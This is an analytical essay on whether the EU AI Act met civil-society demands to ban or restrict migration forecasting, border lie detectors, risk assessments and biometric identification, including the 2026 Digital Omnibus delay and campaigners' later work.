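McGregor and Molnar cite reports that countries of destination passed information from drones and other aircraft to coastguards in transit countries. Those coastguards picked people up and returned them to places where they risked detention and torture. This shows that information about where people are can lead to their forced return. Molnar's argument extends this evidence from drones, which find boats already at sea, to forecasts, which estimate where boats might be. The extension is plausible, because both help a border force decide where to go, but it is untested.

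Coda Story's interviewer made the sensible objection to Molnar that border agencies could predict routes using "their own brains". She replied that the technology "adds a layer of efficiency". If so, the harm depends on how much better the software predicts routes than an experienced officer does, and nobody has published that comparison. Fathallah is less careful at one point, writing that forecasting and risk-assessment systems do "facilitate" pushbacks, although the earlier passage on patrols describes only what they could allow.

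Secrecy makes it hard to investigate whether forecasts are used in pushbacks. Journalists at the Dutch platform Investico asked the coordinators of five EU border projects for their risk indicators and algorithms. According to Investico's *Verantwoording AI onderzoek grensbewaking*, only one coordinator replied, refusing on security grounds, and the Commission did not answer. If outsiders find no record of a forecast behind a pushback, that is therefore weak evidence that none was used.

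### Reception, rescue and the problem of purpose

Forecasts also have uses that people on the move would welcome. Authorities can use them to prepare reception places and to send rescue ships where boats are likely to be in trouble. Authorities present forecasting as a tool for early warning and better planning, and the European Parliamentary Research Service sees clear benefits in careful use of AI at borders. McGregor and Molnar themselves accept that digital tools could speed up procedures and help prevent abuses.

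The coalition's two-part demand would have left these uses legal. Its weakness is that the same forecast can also help an authority stop people, which is clearer for rescue than for reception. A prediction that boats will leave a certain beach on Tuesday is equally useful to a ship taking people to a safe port and a coastguard taking them back. In the drone cases, the coastguards' operations counted as rescues even though they ended in returns. An agency could say, partly truthfully, that its purpose was to save lives and still produce the result the ban was meant to prevent.

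Campaigners can reply that a user's record matters more than the stated purpose. McGregor and Molnar argue that technology is more likely to cause harm when a government introduces it as part of a policy of keeping people out, and they report a concern among researchers and civil society groups that prediction efforts focus on preventing crossings. A rule based on this argument would restrict who may receive route-level forecasts. Auditors could check it more easily than a rule about intentions, because they can see who has access to a system. But border forces might also use the forecasts for rescue, and that use would be lost unless a separate rescue service received them.

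### The 2023 report with the UN human rights office

Molnar's position on forecasting varied from document to document. Lorna McGregor, a professor of human rights law at the University of Essex, led a 2023 study and wrote it with Molnar in collaboration with the UN human rights office (OHCHR). They drew on meetings with more than 70 experts in 2022. The university's *Digital technology discriminating against people at borders study finds* (2023) presented the study as a call for more transparency and said governments should consider banning some technologies.

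In their study, McGregor and Molnar argue that a technology should be banned when it is designed to get around human rights, cannot avoid doing so, or undermines the essence of a right. They include polygraphs and other emotion recognition tools in this category because they are technically flawed, are likely to discriminate, and intrude on freedom of thought. They also say that states should refrain from using remote biometric technologies at borders. They list migration prediction among practices with "substantial human rights risks", not among their examples for a ban.

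McGregor and Molnar propose that states list the technology they already use, publish human rights impact assessments and suspend any tool "which is alleged to produce human rights harms" while they examine it. If states cannot reduce the harm enough, they should withdraw the tool permanently. Molnar later described the study in Just Security as arguing for a moratorium on the riskiest border technologies, such as border surveillance. The term "moratorium" comes from an OHCHR recommendation quoted in the study, but it fairly describes their proposal. In the same article, Molnar went further than the study on forecasting by calling for "red lines" on predictive analytics used for border interdictions.

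A moratorium suits the evidence on forecasting better than an immediate ban. Molnar's argument is uncertain about how precise the forecasts are and who acts on them, and the authorities hold the records that would show this. McGregor and Molnar would make states and companies prove that a tool is safe, so an agency could no longer benefit from keeping those records closed. The drawback is that a halt would be easy to trigger. If an allegation is enough, the asylum agency might have to switch off a forecast that helps governments prepare shelter because someone alleged that a border force had misused it. A workable version would require some minimum of evidence, or would suspend only the border force's access and let planners keep using the forecast.

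According to Verfassungsblog, OHCHR is drafting principles and guidelines on digital border governance that build on the 2023 study and cover impact assessments, data sharing and the oversight of algorithms.

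## How far the AI Act met the demands

The final AI Act contains no ban specific to migration control. In June 2023 Parliament voted for bans that would have partly met three of the coalition's four demands, but negotiators narrowed them that December. The coalition wanted to ban authorities from using forecasting to stop migration, but the Act does not even list forecasting as high-risk.

| Demand | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
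|---|---|---|---|
| Ban forecasting used to stop migration; class other forecasting as high-risk | Neither | All migration forecasting high-risk | Neither |
| Ban individual risk assessment | High-risk | High-risk, plus a ban on predicting offences by profiling, including administrative offences | High-risk; the profiling ban covers only criminal offences |
| Ban emotion recognition and AI lie detectors | High-risk | Ban on inferring emotions at borders; polygraphs high-risk | High-risk; the emotion ban covers only work and education |
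| Ban remote biometric identification at borders | Ban on real-time police use in public places, with exceptions | Ban on all real-time use in public places | Ban on real-time police use in public places, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| Class identification and border surveillance as high-risk | Remote biometric identification only | Yes | Systems that detect, recognise or identify people |
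| Register migration systems publicly | Migration authorities exempt | No exemption | Registration in a non-public section |
| Apply the Act to AI in the large-scale databases | Exemption kept | Within four years | By 31 December 2030 |
| Rights impact assessments and redress | A right to complain | Yes | Yes, with limits |

### From the Council's position to the December deal

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the day the coalition published its open letter. The Council's position kept lie detectors, individual risk assessment and tools for deciding asylum claims on the high-risk list, but removed tools for checking travel documents from it. It also added an exclusion for national security, defence and military uses.

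Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, when it voted in Amendment 226 to prohibit AI that infers emotions "in the areas of law enforcement, border management, in workplace and education institutions". It therefore removed emotion-detection systems from the migration entries on the high-risk list, but Amendment 732 kept polygraphs there, "insofar as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law".

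These two amendments are hard to reconcile. iBorderCtrl's lie detector looked for signs of stress in the face, so it arguably inferred emotions. A border agency could have replied that it was inferring deception, which is not an emotion, and that lawmakers must have expected some polygraphs to remain legal. Parliament could have closed this gap with its new definition of emotion recognition in Amendment 191, which included "thoughts, states of mind or intentions", but the ban mentioned only emotions.

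Amendment 224 had a similar problem. It would have banned profiling to predict a "criminal or administrative offence". The word "administrative" mattered for migration because some member states treat irregular entry or stay as an administrative offence and others as a crime. Yet Amendment 733 kept assessments of "a risk of irregular immigration" on the high-risk list, which implied they would stay legal.

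Parliament accepted half of the coalition's demand on forecasting. Amendment 737 classified as high-risk any system that migration authorities use for "forecasting or prediction of trends related to migration movement and border crossing", whatever the purpose of the forecast. Parliament did not ban any such forecasting.

The three institutions reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. They removed law enforcement and border management from the ban on emotion recognition, administrative offences from the ban on predictions, and forecasting from the high-risk list. Parliament kept some of its gains. Public authorities must assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, people can ask for an explanation of decisions based on such systems, and the database exemption has an end date. The high-risk list also covers tools that assess the reliability of evidence in asylum claims, a request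 the coalition had dropped from its open letter.

### The reasons for the outcome

Trilogues are closed, so there is no public record of who gave up what. When it announced the deal, the Council said the changes for law enforcement reflected the authorities' need to use AI in their work and to keep sensitive operational data confidential. Recital 24 of the Act justifies the national security exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The coalition blamed pressure from member states, law enforcement and the security industry.

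Confidentiality can explain why a register is not public, but not why the Act allows emotion detectors at borders when it bans them in offices. Recital 44 of the adopted text justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is doubtful, emotional expression varies across cultures, and employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. All of these reasons apply to a border interview, and Recital 60 keeps the Commission's 2021 point about how much migrants depend on the authorities. A likely explanation is that governments run the border forces and did not want to give up tools for their own officers.

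The omission of forecasting is easier to defend by the Act's own logic, because the Commission had based the high-risk list on effects on individuals. But that reasoning does not address the coalition's point about patrols.

### A lie detector in a border interview

The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) bans systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. This ban would not cover a border force that used software like iBorderCtrl's to question visitors, though it would apply if the force used such software to read the emotions of its own guards on duty.

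The lie detector would be high-risk, because point 7 of the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists "polygraphs or similar tools" that migration authorities or EU agencies use. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. That argument would fail here, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring a traveller's honesty from her face is profiling.

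The maker would have to manage the system's risks, use suitable data and document how it works. It would also have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum, so 75% accuracy would not automatically rule the system out. The maker would usually check its own compliance. A detector that also counts as emotion recognition, which Annex III lists separately under biometrics, might need an outside assessment.

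The border force would have to assign someone to oversee the system, assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use and tell travellers it was in use. It would also have to register the system, which migration authorities do in a secure, non-public section of the EU database, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* summary. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the details they can leave out, including the data a system uses and its operating logic. Only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can read entries in this section.

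Meeting all these requirements would not make the interview lawful, because Annex III covers migration systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". The main legal obstacle is still data protection and fundamental rights law, as it was under the 2021 proposal. If lawmakers created a legal basis that survived a court challenge, the AI Act would regulate the tool but would not prohibit it.

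### A forecast of sea crossings

None of the Act's prohibitions would apply if a border force bought a tool to predict how many boats will leave a stretch of the Libyan coast next week. The ban on crime prediction concerns the risk that a particular person will commit an offence, not the number of boats.

The high-risk list does not cover migration forecasting tools either. The closest entries in point 7 are risk assessments of "a natural person" and systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons". A tool that estimates next week's departures neither assesses nor identifies individuals. Its maker therefore has none of the duties attached to high-risk systems, and the border force does not have to register it, even in the non-public section. This is true whether officials use the forecast to prepare beds, send rescue ships or intercept boats before anyone aboard can claim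 asylum.

Under the Act, software that picks out people in drone footage of a boat is high-risk because it detects natural persons. Software that scores individual travellers for their risk of irregular migration is also high-risk. A contractor could sell detection and migration forecasting as separate products, and the high-risk duties would then apply only to the detection software. Parliament's amendment would have applied them to both.

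Other laws still apply to forecasting. Data protection rules cover a forecast built from people's phone data, and a pushback is unlawful regardless of what led the patrol to the boat. Recital 60 adds that authorities should never use AI in migration to get around the 1951 Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. The coalition feared forecasting would do something close to this. But a recital only guides how courts read the articles. It imposes no duties, so it could not be the basis for a fine or require a border force to disclose a forecast.

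### Molnar's verdict and the coalition's

Within days of the deal, before the final text was public, Molnar wrote in Just Security that the law fell short on protecting the most vulnerable and seemed to contain no bans on migration technology. She also noted that the ban on emotion recognition covered only workplaces and schools, and the published Act confirmed all three points.

Two of her other statements were overstated. She wrote that the Act "explicitly leaves room" for technology Frontex wants, such as predictive tools, but the Act does so only implicitly, by omitting forecasting. She also wrote that the EU "did not take even a fraction" of the position in her study with McGregor. That is fair if she meant their proposed moratorium, but less fair if she meant the whole study, which also called for human rights impact assessments, a version of which the Act requires.

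In May 2024, Molnar again placed AI lie detectors among "unregulated" technologies in the Berkman Klein Center's *Deadly digital frontiers*. By then the European Parliament had approved a text that regulates them as high-risk, although its requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

When Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the coalition responded with a statement, EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, which lists Molnar's Refugee Law Lab among the members. The coalition was correct in its central complaint that lawmakers refused to ban discriminatory risk assessment and forecasting used for pushbacks. Its broader claim that prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context" is wrong as worded, because several bans apply to everyone, including border forces. For example, Frontex could not build a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet.

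The coalition was also clearly wrong to say that "biometric identification systems" and fingerprint scanners were missing from the high-risk list in Annex III. The list includes remote biometric identification under biometrics. Point 7, on migration, also covers identification at close range, except for verifying travel documents. The biometrics entry leaves out one-to-one verification, such as a passport gate that checks whether a traveller's face matches the passport photo.

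An AI fingerprint scanner is high-risk if officers enforcing immigration rules use it to identify a stranger by searching for their prints in a database, but probably not if it only confirms a claimed identity. The ban on real-time identification is little use at the border because it covers only law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and Recital 19 excludes border control from those spaces.

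The statement is more accurate on secrecy. Migration authorities must register their AI systems, contrary to what the coalition suggested, but the public cannot see the entries. The coalition concluded that it would be "impossible" for affected people and journalists to know where authorities use AI. That is too strong, because procurement notices and leaks can still reveal some uses, but Breyer's lawsuit over iBorderCtrl showed that a formal request for documents can yield little.

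The coalition warned of a "blanket exemption" for anything a government deems relevant to national security. Article 2 excludes systems that authorities use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act still covers a risk assessment tool that border police also use for routine immigration checks. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases about communications data, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. The coalition's fear is more realistic about enforcement than about the Act's wording. If a government wrongly claims the exclusion and leaves a system off the register, outsiders may never learn that there is something to challenge.

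The coalition was right that AI in Eurodac, the Schengen Information System and ETIAS would not have to comply fully until 2030. The final rule is still much better than the Commission's open-ended exemption. Only components in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, and the prohibitions apply to them regardless.

### The rules in December 2026

The Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved the content of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Guidelines cannot extend a ban beyond the wording of the law, so they did not add lie detectors at borders to the practices banned under Article 5.

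The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records.

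The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including those for migration, to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared.

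For border authorities, the delay is longer than sixteen months. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The cut-off for counting as an existing system moved from August 2026 to December 2027, while the 2030 deadline stayed the same. A company that sells one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling identical units on the same terms. A border force that found a legal basis for using a lie detector could therefore buy one in 2027 and use it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

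The omnibus did not change the high-risk list, the non-public register or the date for the large-scale databases. Lawmakers did add bans to Article 5 on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU can therefore add prohibitions when there is enough political support, as it did just over two years after passing the Act, but none of the new bans concerned migration.

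Several coalition members had campaigned against the omnibus. Amnesty International's *EU* statement on the May deal, joined by EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, asked lawmakers to reject it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objected that authorities were already using AI in migration and policing, so a delay would leave people unprotected for longer. Campaigners had more success on a narrower point, the Commission's plan to abolish registration for listed systems whose makers claim that they are not high-risk. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed the plan, and lawmakers kept a simplified version of the duty to register. The public gains little from this in migration, where those entries are also hidden.

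The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition has meanwhile turned to the laws that give police and border agencies their powers and data. In March 2025 it published EDRi's *Stop Europol's Trojan Horse* (2025), a statement in which 168 organisations and experts called for the rejection of a regulation expanding Europol's role against migrant smuggling. Digital Watch's *LIBE backs new Europol Regulation despite data protection and discrimination warnings* reports that Parliament's civil liberties committee backed the regulation by 59 votes to 10. The full Parliament approved it on 25 November 2025.

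Twelve coalition members also signed an open letter against a proposed deportation law, arguing that it would expand digital surveillance. Statewatch's *EU proposed deportation law fuels far-right narratives and should be withdrawn* reproduces the letter. In September 2025 the coalition opposed plans to give Frontex more surveillance capacity. In EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (July 2026), the coalition criticised a further proposal to expand Europol's powers, with a budget of €3 billion.
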